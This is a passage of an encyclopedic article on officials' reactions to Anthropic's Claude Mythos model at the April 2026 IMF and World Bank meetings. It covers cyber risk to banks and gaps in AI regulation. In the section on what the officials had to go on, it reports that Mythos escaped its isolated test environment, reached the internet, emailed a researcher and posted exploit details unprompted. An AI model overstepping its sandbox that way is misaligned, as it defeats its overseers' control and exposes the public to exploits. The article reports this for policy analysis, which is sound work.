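# Claude Mythos at the April 2026 IMF and World Bank spring meetings

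## The meetings, the model and the week before

Claude Mythos Preview (Mythos) is an AI model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic chose not to put it on general release because it was good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. On 13 April, finance ministers and central bank governors gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, and the World Bank, which finances development. Many officials arrived with questions about Mythos because banks and payment systems depend on the same kinds of software that Anthropic had been testing.

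The Financial Times reported that concern over Mythos dominated the week's discussions. The Irish Times also ran the report, under the title *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Officials had a second model to consider, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, had tuned for cybersecurity work and offered only to vetted users.

### How the spring meetings work

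The members of the IMF and the World Bank meet twice a year, in April and October. Each of the 191 member countries has a governor at each institution, usually its finance minister, central bank governor or development minister. A much larger number of bankers, academics, journalists and campaigners also attend. According to the IMF's *Annual and Spring Meetings* (2024), attendance has traditionally passed 10,000.

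The spring meetings centre on two committees, according to the World Bank. The first is the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), a group of 25 ministers and governors who steer the IMF. Saudi Arabia's finance minister, Mohammed Aljadaan, chairs it. The IMF says the committee works by consensus, without formal votes, and normally closes with a communiqué that guides the Fund's work for the next six months. In April 2026 it closed with a chair's summary instead. The second is the Development Committee, which advises the governors on development and the money it requires.

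These sessions are closed to the public. *What are the World Bank and IMF Annual Meetings* (2022), a guide to the October meetings by the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors both institutions, distinguishes the closed official meetings from the many formal and informal events around them. The April week follows the same pattern. Some of the events are public, including press conferences, seminars and a forum for civil society groups. Think tanks also run their own events. The Atlantic Council in Washington, for instance, interviews governors and ministers and publishes the recordings. Delegations hold private talks with IMF and World Bank staff, with each other and with banks, and most of these leave no public record.

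The same person can speak in several capacities within a day, with different authority each time. A communiqué commits the committee but has to satisfy all its members, so it tends to be slow and bland. A remark on television can be blunter because it commits nobody else, and much of what the public knows about Mythos at the spring meetings comes from such remarks.

Four other bodies come up repeatedly in accounts of the week. The G7 is the group of seven large advanced economies, whose finance ministers and central bank governors met in Washington under France's presidency. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is where major economies coordinate financial regulation. Its plenary draws on 25 jurisdictions, international institutions and standard-setting bodies, and decides by consensus, according to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank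 of England, chairs the FSB.

The Group of Thirty (G30) is a private body of current and former central bankers, financiers and academics, founded in 1978. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, chairs it. Members take part in a personal capacity (Group of Thirty, *Andrés Velasco, Dean of the School of Public Policy*, 2025), so a serving governor who speaks there does not speak for their central bank. The Institute of International Finance is the financial industry's global association, with about 400 members in more than 60 countries (Institute of International Finance, *Who We Are*). It lobbies regulators and hosts events where bankers and officials meet.

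### What Anthropic announced on 7 April

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. Large programs contain many flaws that nobody ever manages to turn into an attack. A "zero-day" is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so no fix exists.

Attackers also combine flaws, which security specialists call chaining. One flaw may give an intruder only the rights of an ordinary user, and a second may turn those rights into control of the whole machine, though each looks tolerable alone. Looking back in May, Anthropic's researchers said in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that they had been most worried by Mythos's ability both to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and to assemble those blocks into a complete one.

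The company made its case in two documents on 7 April. The public announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mythos had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. It gave three examples, all repaired by then:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine from a distance;
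- a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem;
- a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, that took an ordinary user to complete control.

Only the Linux case ends with the attacker in control of the machine. The OpenBSD flaw causes a crash, which is serious for a firewall or a payment service but is not theft. The company's own specialists did not rate the FFmpeg flaw critical and thought it would be hard to build a working exploit from it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give that assessment in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the longer technical post that describes how they tested the model.

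They asked Mythos to write working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that its developers had already fixed. Mythos succeeded 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had earlier succeeded twice in several hundred attempts at the same task. Expertise also seemed to matter less. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and found a complete one the next morning.

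Carlini and colleagues extrapolated the figure of "thousands" from 198 of the model's reports that professional reviewers had checked by hand. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those reports and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that they could not be certain of the severity of flaws that nobody had yet reviewed. Outsiders could check very little, because over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unrepaired and publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some of them, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would later let anyone confirm that the company had held a given document in April.

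A ministry reading this in the second week of April therefore had a detailed account from the company that made the model, with a few cases it could inspect and a long list it had to take on trust. The same month, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested Mythos and found it more capable in cybersecurity than earlier models but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. That result fits Anthropic's account, because Anthropic's strongest evidence was about finding flaws in programs, which is a different task from breaking into a well-defended bank.

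Instead of a general release, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Its eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, so the figure of "about 40 companies" reported in the press was too low. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and promised a public report on the results within 90 days. It hoped to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

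Anthropic also warned in the announcement that, given the pace of AI progress, "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. Officials in Washington would repeat this warning all week. The technical post gives a reason to believe it. Carlini and colleagues reported that nobody had trained Mythos specifically to break software; the ability had come along with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised. Every leading AI company is pursuing those improvements, so holding back one model does little more than delay the spread of these capabilities.

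Carlini and colleagues were fairly optimistic about the long run. When automated bug-hunting tools first came into wide use, people feared that attackers would gain most from them, but the tools are now a standard part of defence. The researchers expected AI models to go the same way, with developers catching flaws before new code ships. They cautioned that the period before then might be "tumultuous". For a bank supervisor, that period is the main problem, because a bank stays exposed to a flaw until somebody has written the repair and the bank has installed it.

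### From 7 to 18 April

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that on the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to the Treasury to make sure that banks knew of the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. Bloomberg first reported the meeting two days after it took place, and two sources confirmed it that day for Reuters' *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system as a whole and unrelated to the Trump administration's legal fight with Anthropic.

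The main events of the next eleven days are below. Dates for official sessions come from the IMF's calendar (2026) and the Development Committee's *Future Meetings*.

- Tuesday 7 April: Anthropic announced Mythos and Project Glasswing. Bessent and Powell met the bank chiefs.
- Thursday 9 April: News of the Treasury meeting broke. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, opened the run-up to the spring meetings with a speech on the economic shock from the war in the Middle East.
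- Friday 10 April: Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out". In its own announcement Anthropic had described discussions with the government but no such agreement. Canada's central bank and finance ministry met bank executives about cybersecurity, with Mythos among the topics.
- Sunday 12 April: Georgieva told CBS News that the world could not protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks, as AFP's *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* recorded.
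- Monday 13 April: The spring meetings opened.
- Tuesday 14 April: The IMF presented its *Global Financial Stability Report*, the twice-yearly assessment of risks to the financial system, and its growth forecasts.
- Wednesday 15 April: The IMF presented its *Fiscal Monitor*, on public finances, and Georgieva set out her policy agenda for the Fund.
- Thursday 16 April: The Development Committee met, and the IMFC began a two-day meeting. The French Finance Ministry (2026) issued a statement on the G7 talks. The Financial Times dated OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4-Cyber to this day.
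- Friday 17 April: The IMFC held its plenary session, and Aljadaan and Georgieva briefed the press.
- Saturday 18 April: The meetings closed.

### What delegates had expected to discuss

The Financial Times reported on 17 April that, until just over a week earlier, most policymakers had expected to spend the week on the conflict in the Middle East, strains in private credit and high government debt.

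The war was the largest of these. Fighting with Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, and an uneasy ceasefire was holding. The Atlantic Council's *Inside the IMF-World Bank Spring Meetings as leaders grapple with war* (2026) called the result an unprecedented global energy shock. It also cited new IMF research which found that output in economies caught up in wars falls by about 3% at the outset, with a cumulative loss of roughly 7% within five years and damage still visible after a decade.

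The war worsened debt problems by raising energy prices and borrowing costs for countries that already owed too much. According to RegFollower's (2026) summary of the *Fiscal Monitor* briefing, governments had to choose between shielding households from rising prices and protecting their own finances. Several delegations also had urgent business with the Fund, and *Emerging economies in focus at IMF World Bank meetings*, a Reuters preview published in The Straits Times, described some of it. Senegal was negotiating a new programme after the IMF halted a $1.8 billion loan over the discovery of billions in undisclosed debt. Mozambique wanted to restructure its debt. Egypt relies on imported energy and remittances from the Gulf, and some observers thought it would ask for a bigger loan.

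Private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly to companies, worried regulators for a different reason. Funds rarely sell these loans, so losses can build up for some time before anyone outside the funds sees them.

The previews still covered these subjects after news of the Treasury meeting came out. On 12 April, three days after the story broke, ThePrint's *World finance chiefs gather for IMF spring meet amid Iran war fallout* (2026) reported that policymakers were coming to Washington to assess the economic damage from the war, and the Reuters preview of 13 April opened with the same shock. If Mythos did come to dominate the discussions, it probably did so after the delegates had arrived.

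## The IMF's warning: Georgieva, Adrian and Katz

Three senior IMF officials talked publicly about AI and cybersecurity that week. Georgieva spoke first, in the CBS interview of 12 April. Tobias Adrian, the Fund's financial counsellor and head of its monetary and capital markets department, discussed it at a press briefing on 14 April. The Financial Times quoted Dan Katz, the Fund's deputy head, a few days later. All three thought the danger was serious, but much of what they said was about cyber risk in general, even though it was reported in stories about Mythos.

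### Georgieva on CBS

Most of the interview, for the Sunday programme *Face the Nation*, was about oil, gas and the war. According to CBS News' *Full transcript* (2026), the presenter, Margaret Brennan, raised cyber risk late in the conversation. She mentioned the urgent meeting that Bessent and Powell had held with Wall Street leaders about a new Anthropic model, then asked Georgieva whether she was concerned and why the officials were scared. Georgieva answered that the risks "have been growing exponentially" and that the Fund was concerned. She wanted more attention to guardrails that would protect financial stability as AI spreads. When Brennan observed that such guardrails did not really exist yet, Georgieva said the world lacked the ability to "protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks". She added that the Fund was working with its members on a common understanding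 of the risks and that "time is not our friend on this one".

The international monetary system is the set of arrangements through which countries exchange currencies, hold reserves and settle what they owe each other. No single authority runs its computers. A payment from one country to another may pass through two or three commercial banks, a messaging network and the settlement systems of two central banks, under several different supervisors. This is the practical case for the cooperation Georgieva wanted among the major central banks. She granted that the United States had addressed the issue at home, but said it could easily come up elsewhere. One reason for unease abroad, according to AFP, was that foreign companies might miss out on the preparation because Anthropic was testing the model with major American firms.

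Georgieva said "Yes, we are concerned" in answer to a question about Mythos, so the remark can fairly be read as covering the model, though she did not name it or Anthropic. Her sentence about the monetary system is broader, and she could have said it before Mythos existed. She did not say what the model could do or suggest that anyone had used it against a bank. CBS News' *IMF chief concerned about cybersecurity risks posed by Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, which ran before the broadcast, quoted her alongside Anthropic's claims about thousands of severe vulnerabilities. AFP quoted her accurately, but under a headline about "AI cyber threats", where she had said "cyber risks". The trade publication Capacity's *Finance leaders in Washington issue stark warning on AI cyber threats* (2026) put a shortened version of her sentence in quotation marks.

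She gave no figures for "exponentially". The Fund's fullest published evidence was two years old by then. Barbosa, Chen and colleagues, in a chapter of the April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, drew on records of more than 170,000 cyber incidents at about 90,000 companies. They found that:

- attacks had almost doubled since before the Covid-19 pandemic;
- nearly a fifth of all incidents hit financial firms;
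- most direct losses were small, at around $0.5 million, but the risk of an extreme loss of $2.5 billion or more had grown.

They cautioned that some of the increase may reflect better reporting, although the totals are probably still too low because many firms don't disclose attacks. The figures show fast growth, but no incident had yet shaken the financial system as a whole. They support Georgieva's worry better than they support the adverb she used to express it.

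Just before the cyber exchange, Georgieva had spoken at greater length about AI and jobs. One in ten American jobs already required new skills, she said, while the routine jobs in which young people start their careers were disappearing. In this part of the interview she said "I don't think that we are ready" for AI. Her big worry was that the world could not stay focused on the subject for long enough.

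Her own press briefing on 15 April somewhat supported her point. In the transcript published by the Jamaican outlet Our Today, *It is crucial that Jamaica builds resilience to climatic shocks* (2026), ten journalists asked her questions, including reporters from the Financial Times and Bloomberg, but none asked about Mythos, AI or cybersecurity. Georgieva did not raise Mythos or cybersecurity either, and she mentioned AI only once, as one of the subjects on which South-East Asian countries were cooperating. She said financial stability seemed for now to be "holding relatively well".

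The policy agenda she presented that day, *The Managing Director's Global Policy Agenda* (IMF, 2026), adds little on the matter. It covers AI mainly in terms of growth, jobs and inequality, and mentions cyber risk in a line about the wider scope of the Fund's financial sector assessments. The staff had presumably drafted most of it before 7 April. So her strongest warning that week came in reply to a television presenter's question, and the agenda did not repeat it. By June she was discussing the model by name and calling it "just the beginning" (Stan, 2026, *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*).

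### Adrian on sound banks and cyber threats

Adrian's briefing on 14 April launched the new edition of the *Global Financial Stability Report*. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report Press Briefing* (2026) quotes his opening statement at length, and it was fairly reassuring. He said that markets had stayed orderly through the war and that banks were well capitalised and liquid, so the banking system was "not a worry" at "this particular juncture". He then listed the remaining risks, placing public debt and leveraged investors well ahead of AI, and ended by saying that cybersecurity was an AI risk that needed careful management.

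Later in the briefing, Adrian called AI a "very powerful tool that can be used for good and for bad", according to Bloomberg's *IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks* (2026). He said governments and regulators should "stay at the frontier" of the threats, be "extremely proactive" about their policy frameworks for cybersecurity and have the "operational readiness to act when necessary". PYMNTS's *IMF Warns Governments to Keep Close Watch on AI Threats*, citing Bloomberg's report, adds that Adrian thought it extremely important for global financial stability that authorities deal with any cyber threat very quickly. It also reports that he described the previous week's events as an effort to make sure that AI protected financial institutions, a calmer reading than the one in Brennan's question.

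A listener could be forgiven for finding this inconsistent. If AI threatens the world's banks, how can the banking system not be a worry?

Adrian based his reassurance on capital and liquidity. Capital absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors and other creditors suffer any. Liquidity is the cash a bank can raise quickly when people want their money back. Supervisors have worked to build up both since the 2008 crisis, and the banks looked strong on both. Neither measures whether an intruder can get into a bank's payment software. An intruder who does can leave even a bank with plenty of capital unable to send payments or trust its own record of who owns what.

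In November 2023 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand money, hit the American arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the country's largest bank. According to Barbosa and colleagues, the attack stopped the American arm from clearing trades and temporarily disrupted the market for US government debt. Outages can also happen without an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a June 2026 IMF paper by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, cites technical failures in the Bank of England's settlement system in 2023 and in the euro area's in February 2025, both of which spilled over into core financial markets.

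Sound finances help a bank after a cyberattack. If frightened depositors start to withdraw their money, a bank with ample cash can keep paying them for longer while its engineers restore the systems. To that extent, Adrian's good news about the banks was also good news about cyber risk, though he had said that resilience was "not assured in all states of the world".

The two statements are compatible, but the reassurance was narrower than it sounded. He does not seem to have explained the difference, but the June paper does. Adrian and colleagues write that supervisors have long treated operational resilience, the ability to keep services running through a disruption, as secondary to financial resilience. They argue that operational resilience now needs urgent emphasis.

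Staying at the frontier is also hard for supervisors. In April the most advanced model was Mythos, which Anthropic had shared with a few dozen organisations, and supervisors without access had to rely on other people's descriptions of it. Test scores were a poor substitute for access because Mythos had solved every task in Cybench, a standard set of cybersecurity problems, so the test could no longer show how much further its abilities went. Adrian and colleagues warn that authorities who rely on such scores, or on developers' own certificates, may underestimate the abilities that matter most for financial stability.

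### What operational readiness involves

In his opening statement Adrian had also urged countries to be "operationally ready to inject liquidity". For a central bank, this means having the lending facility in place, the legal terms agreed and staff who know whom to call, so that it can lend within hours of a panic. Being ready for a cyberattack means making the same kind of arrangements in advance for a less familiar emergency.

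If an AI model found a flaw in software that hundreds of banks use, and criminals learned of it before most of the banks had installed the fix, a supervisor would first need to know which banks run the software. Banks often buy such software as part of a service from another company, so this information may be in contracts the supervisor has never seen. The supervisor would also need prompt reports from the banks under attack, in a common format, to tell whether the attack was limited to one bank or aimed at all of them. Adrian and colleagues recommend better knowledge of shared suppliers and faster, standardised reporting.

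Many authorities were a long way from this. The World Economic Forum (2023) published the results of an IMF survey of central banks and supervisors:

- 54% had no dedicated system for reporting cyber incidents;
- 64% did not require firms to test their cyber defences, or give further guidance on it;
- 68% had no specialist risk unit within their supervision department;
- 42% had no dedicated regulation on cybersecurity or technology risk.

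A year later Barbosa and colleagues found that emerging and developing economies had generally improved, though arrangements in several countries were still inadequate. This evidence does not depend on Mythos, and it is the best support for Georgieva's claim that the world could not protect the monetary system.

A central bank usually runs the system through which banks settle with one another, so it needs a way to keep settling if that system fails or if it can no longer trust the data. It also has to be able to lend to a healthy bank whose computers are down, which is difficult when that bank cannot confirm what collateral it holds. Adrian and colleagues advise central banks to plan for emergency lending during a cyberattack and to run crisis exercises that combine the technical problem with its financial consequences. Withdrawals and forced asset sales may start before engineers restore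 the server, and a purely technical drill would miss them.

The speed of attacks makes all this urgent. Adrian and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to others on the same network, 65% less than a year earlier. Attacks by groups using AI rose by 89% between 2024 and 2025. Regulators cannot convene a committee within 29 minutes, so important decisions have to be made in advance, such as who may disconnect a bank from the payment system and who tells the public. The paper recommends that banks divide their networks into compartments and strictly limit access to each one, so that a single break-in does not expose everything.

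The delay between discovering a flaw and repairing it is also a risk. The IMF's *Cyber Resilience*, a speech from January 2023, described this "window of vulnerability" and warned of major disruption when attackers find a flaw first. Mythos threatened to multiply these windows. Supervisors cannot write the repairs, which is the job of the software's developers, but they can press banks to install them faster. However, a bank that rushes an untested repair into its payment system may cause the outage it was trying to prevent.

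### What the Fund can do itself

The IMF influences cybersecurity through governments and central banks, because it doesn't supervise banks or run a network through which the world's banks settle payments. It does this in three main ways.

One is surveillance, the Fund's term for its regular reviews of members' economies and policies. The important part for cyber risk is the Financial Sector Assessment Program, in which IMF staff examine a country's banks, markets and supervisors in depth. These assessments now cover cyber risk, and a current review of the programme aims to give more priority to systemic topics such as AI. The assessments are slow. The Fund completed three in the six months before the meetings, while giving economic assessments and policy advice to 51 countries. Most members will therefore wait years for an assessment, whereas Anthropic expected other developers to catch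 up with Mythos before long.

General advice reaches more countries. IMF staff published a guide to good practice in cyber regulation in 2026. In May, senior officials explained in a blog post how AI-driven attacks could destabilise the financial system. Computer Weekly's *AI cyber attack threatens global financial crisis, warns International Monetary Fund* describes the post.

The Fund also offers training and technical help. Adrian told the briefing that it had supported its members on cybersecurity for "over eight years" (IMF, *Press Briefing Transcript*, 2026). Capacity reports that this help went to regulators and central banks that were building their frameworks. It is probably the Fund's most useful contribution, because poorer countries run much of the same software as rich ones with far fewer people to defend it. Adrian and colleagues add that banks in these countries often depend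 on small local suppliers for specialised programs, and that such suppliers take longer to issue fixes.

The IMF has no power over AI companies and could not have ordered Anthropic to release Mythos, withhold it or show it to a foreign central bank. Its strongest tool is the conditions it attaches to its loans. Those bind borrowing governments, and the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, is not a borrower. In the June paper, Adrian and colleagues describe the governance of the most advanced AI as "largely voluntary and developer-led" and address their seven recommendations to national authorities.

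Katz, the IMF's deputy head and previously Bessent's chief of staff at the US Treasury, called the cyber risks from digital technology "immense" in a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. He said the subject would be "absolutely essential on the international agenda for the next few months". Like Georgieva, he did not mention Mythos in the words the newspaper quoted. His was the most practical of the three interventions because he was predicting what governments would spend their time on, and he has some say in that, since the Fund can put a subject in front of finance ministers. His prediction was also easy to check later, though it did not commit anyone to a rule, a budget or a deadline.

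### What the three officials had to go on

None of the three said they had used Mythos or watched anyone test it, though they may have learned more in private. Some American authorities were believed to have access to the model, and the Treasury was talking to regulators. If the IMF tested Mythos, it has not published the results. It appears to have relied on others, since the June paper by Adrian and colleagues bases its account of the model on Anthropic's documents and a single outside evaluation.

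One of those documents is the system card, a 244-page safety evaluation that Anthropic published on 7 April. Adrian and colleagues' summary of the evidence includes a containment failure during a controlled test. Mythos escaped from Anthropic's isolated environment, reached the internet and emailed a researcher. It then posted details of an exploit on public websites without being instructed to. A bank planning to run the model on its own systems would want to know this. Neither Georgieva in her interview nor Adrian and Katz in their reported remarks mentioned it.

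The AI Security Institute published the outside evaluation on 13 April. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" exercises, which require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. It was also the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. CBS had already broadcast Georgieva's interview, so she was relying on what Anthropic had said and on the reaction of American officials. Adrian spoke a day after the evaluation was published. He could have cited its findings to show that the concern no longer rested on the company's word alone, but they do not appear in the published accounts of his briefing.

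Georgieva's point about weak defences drew on years of IMF work and would stand even if Anthropic had exaggerated everything. Most of Adrian's advice would still be useful too, because incident reporting, crisis drills and divided networks also protect against ordinary criminals. But the warning that "time is not our friend" depends on how soon attackers will have tools like Mythos. In the second week of April, the main public source on that was a prediction by Anthropic, which knew more about the question than anyone else but also had a product to sell.

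The officials could say little about how exposed each country's banks were, which is what a visiting finance minister would most want to know. Finding out would have required running the model against the software those banks use. On 16 April, Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) reported that policymakers in Washington had "far more questions than answers" about Mythos.

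## Lagarde and Bailey on rules for powerful AI models

The IMF's officials talked mostly about how banks and supervisors could defend themselves. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), and Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England also asked whether anyone outside the companies that build the models should have a say in what those companies release. Lagarde said there was no framework for this, and Bailey asked when governments should write the rules.

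### Lagarde on Bloomberg Television

Francine Lacqua of Bloomberg interviewed Lagarde at the spring meetings on Tuesday 14 April. The title of Bloomberg's recording, *ECB's Christine Lagarde Talks Iran War's Impact, Rates and AI*, roughly reflects the interview's priorities. Reuters' *ECB has not made its mind up on rates, Lagarde says* (2026) led with interest rates, which investors expected the ECB to raise as the war pushed up fuel prices.

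Lagarde called Anthropic and Mythos "a good example of a responsible company" that sees how useful its invention could be, but said that "if it falls in the wrong hands, it could be really bad". She said everybody was keen to have a framework to operate within, but she did not think there was "a governance framework that is there to actually mind those things", and said "we need to work on that".

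A governance framework, in this sense, is a set of rules and institutions that settle what a developer must test, whom it must tell about the results and who can stop a release. Lagarde's remarks, as The Irish Times carried them, do not go into that detail. Her praise for Anthropic is part of her case, though. If a responsible company was all that kept Mythos out of the wrong hands, the world had been relying on the company's character. Spelled out, the argument runs:

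1. Anthropic held Mythos back by its own choice.
2. Other developers will soon build models that are as good at attacking software, and some of them may choose differently.
3. No public body can require the same restraint of them.
4. Governments therefore need a framework that can.

### One company's restraint

In the week of the meetings, Anthropic was still deciding who could use the model. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did not have access, although Anthropic said it had briefed the agency before announcing Mythos. In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, Scorah and Petras (2026) called the company's warning laudable but objected that it had handpicked the recipients, most of them big technology firms, and left out every group that works on holding AI companies to account. They were worried about who gets a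 say, while Lagarde was concerned about whether the next company would be as careful.

Anthropic did not have full control over who got its models. In late May, Bailey told Bloomberg TV that the company was willing to share them on a trial basis but that this had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", Reuters reported. He could not explain why the process differed from one company to another. So a government could influence who got a model without any published rule or a framework that other countries could rely on.

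The prediction about rivals had good support at the time. On 13 April Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that Mythos was "not a special model", according to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder*. He expected equally capable models from other companies soon, and open-source ones from China within a year and a half. His admission is more believable because companies normally prefer to describe their products as unique. Britain's AI Security Institute also thought it likely that developers would build more such models, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. The BBC's sources in the financial industry said that another prominent American company might soon release one without the same safeguards, but they were anonymous and named no company.

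Clark's prediction came true within weeks. The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, which Bailey wrote that summer, describes Mythos as "no longer the only model of its kind" and cites the AI Security Institute's April evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Rules requiring restraint are hardest to apply to open-source models. Anthropic could limit access to Mythos because it kept control of the model. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, users can remove its safeguards, as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warned in Fortune's *Anthropic Mythos cybersecurity capabilities highlight problem of AI’s concentration of power* (2026). Neither the developer nor a regulator can recall the downloaded copies, so a rule on release only works if it applies before publication.

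### The rules that already existed

Lagarde's claim that there was no framework was too strong. The main exception was in the European Union, where she works. Its AI Act sets duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. The duties are stricter for models that pose a systemic risk, roughly the risk of harm on a very large scale. A code of practice explains how to comply, and Anthropic had committed to it. Mythos was not offered in Europe, but on 17 April Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that this commitment obliged Anthropic to assess and mitigate risks even from a service "that may or may not be offered in Europe", according to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026).

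This constrained developers, but less tightly than Lagarde seemed to want. A developer can mitigate a risk by filtering out dangerous requests, without withholding the model. The obligation Regnier described came from a code that companies sign voluntarily. The Act itself applies to models that companies put on the EU market, but a criminal could attack a bank in Frankfurt with a model sold only elsewhere.

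Enforcement was even weaker. The Act did not let the Commission fine makers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. The Commission could also designate certain models as systemic risks, but it had not designated Mythos when The Parliament Magazine published *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* in May. Early that month, Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, said the Commission had met Anthropic and was still assessing what Mythos meant for EU law (Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026)).

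The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, sets common rules for how banks and other financial firms manage the risks in their computer systems. GRC Report's *EBA Expands Oversight Role as DORA & MiCA Reshape European Banking Supervision* explains that DORA also moved the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes many of the EU's banking rules, towards direct oversight of the technology companies that banks depend on most.

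In Washington, François-Louis Michaud, the EBA's new head, pointed to those powers. The authority had been hiring cybersecurity specialists to use them, and he told the Financial Times that "we are not starting from scratch". But he had no ready answer to Mythos, and said the response was "a process that is starting". Cyprus Mail's *European banks face stress tests as geopolitical tensions hit record levels* (2026) quotes him as saying that the EBA's board discussed cyber threats at every meeting, and also reports that the ECB was about to ask banks how prepared they were.

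DORA protects the target of an attack. Supervisors can use it to make a bank find its weak points and manage its suppliers, but it gives them no power over a developer whose model an attacker uses, unless banks also rely on that developer as a supplier. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) points out that DORA also does not entitle a bank to test the model on the bank's own software.

Britain had more expertise than legal power. It could test Mythos through the AI Security Institute, but Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) observes that Britain's approach relied entirely on developers' goodwill. Officials in Washington told the Financial Times that they were worried about the lack of regulation for AI companies and were looking at working with the companies. Lagarde was wrong that nobody had written any rules, but her concern was justified, because no authority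 in Europe or Britain had a tested way to stop a less careful company from releasing a model like Mythos.

### Bailey's question about timing

At Columbia University in New York on 14 April, Bailey said that Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) reported the remark. He was more measured in Washington, where he also spoke as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB). He called Mythos "a very serious challenge for all of us" and said it showed "how fast the AI world moves". Regulators around the world, he said, would need to evaluate the threat to the financial system quickly. He told the BBC that they had to look carefully at what Mythos could mean for cyber crime.

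Evaluating a model requires access to it, and most European regulators had none. They could not find out how much they needed rules on access until Anthropic agreed to help them. The company did brief the FSB in May, according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026).

Bailey was less sure about what should follow the evaluation. He asked, "What is the optimum moment to frame the rules of the road?" He said regulators risk missing the target and "distorting the evolution" of the technology if they act too early, but "things can get out of control" if they act too late.

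An early rule can easily miss the models it is meant to cover, as Mythos shows. If a government had required a licence in 2025 for any model trained specifically to break into software, the rule would have covered the specially tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber but missed Mythos, whose skill was a by-product of general progress. Restricting every model that finds flaws could distort the technology's development, since defenders need the same ability to fix those flaws. Expensive compulsory tests might also exclude all but the few companies that can pay for them.

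Clark's forecast of Chinese open-source models within a year and a half means that rules would come too late after roughly October 2027. That is not long for the FSB, which works by consensus.

The EU's experience supports both of Bailey's worries. Its legislators wrote the AI Act's section on general-purpose models before anything like Mythos existed, and Tech Policy Press credits them with foresight. In spring 2026, negotiators were trying to delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that they failed to agree, mainly because of differences over machinery and medical devices.

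Bailey's question is easier to answer for some rules than for others. A duty to tell the authorities about a dangerous ability before release, and to let them test the model, would do little harm if it proved unnecessary. Regulators could write it without knowing how the technology will develop. A licensing system is much harder to get right and more harmful if it is wrong. Regulating too early is also easier to undo than regulating too late, because a parliament can amend a law but nobody can withdraw an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a reason to start early with disclosure and testing and to take longer over licences.

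Bailey did not go that far in his reported remarks. He said elsewhere that the cyber threat "never goes away" and that public servants could only "keep mitigating it", according to City AM's *Bank of England*. These remarks suggest that he expected any rules to need regular revision. By August he was asking authorities to support the safe and responsible release of models, in a letter to the G20 that the FSB (2026) published.

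### Doubts about a common framework

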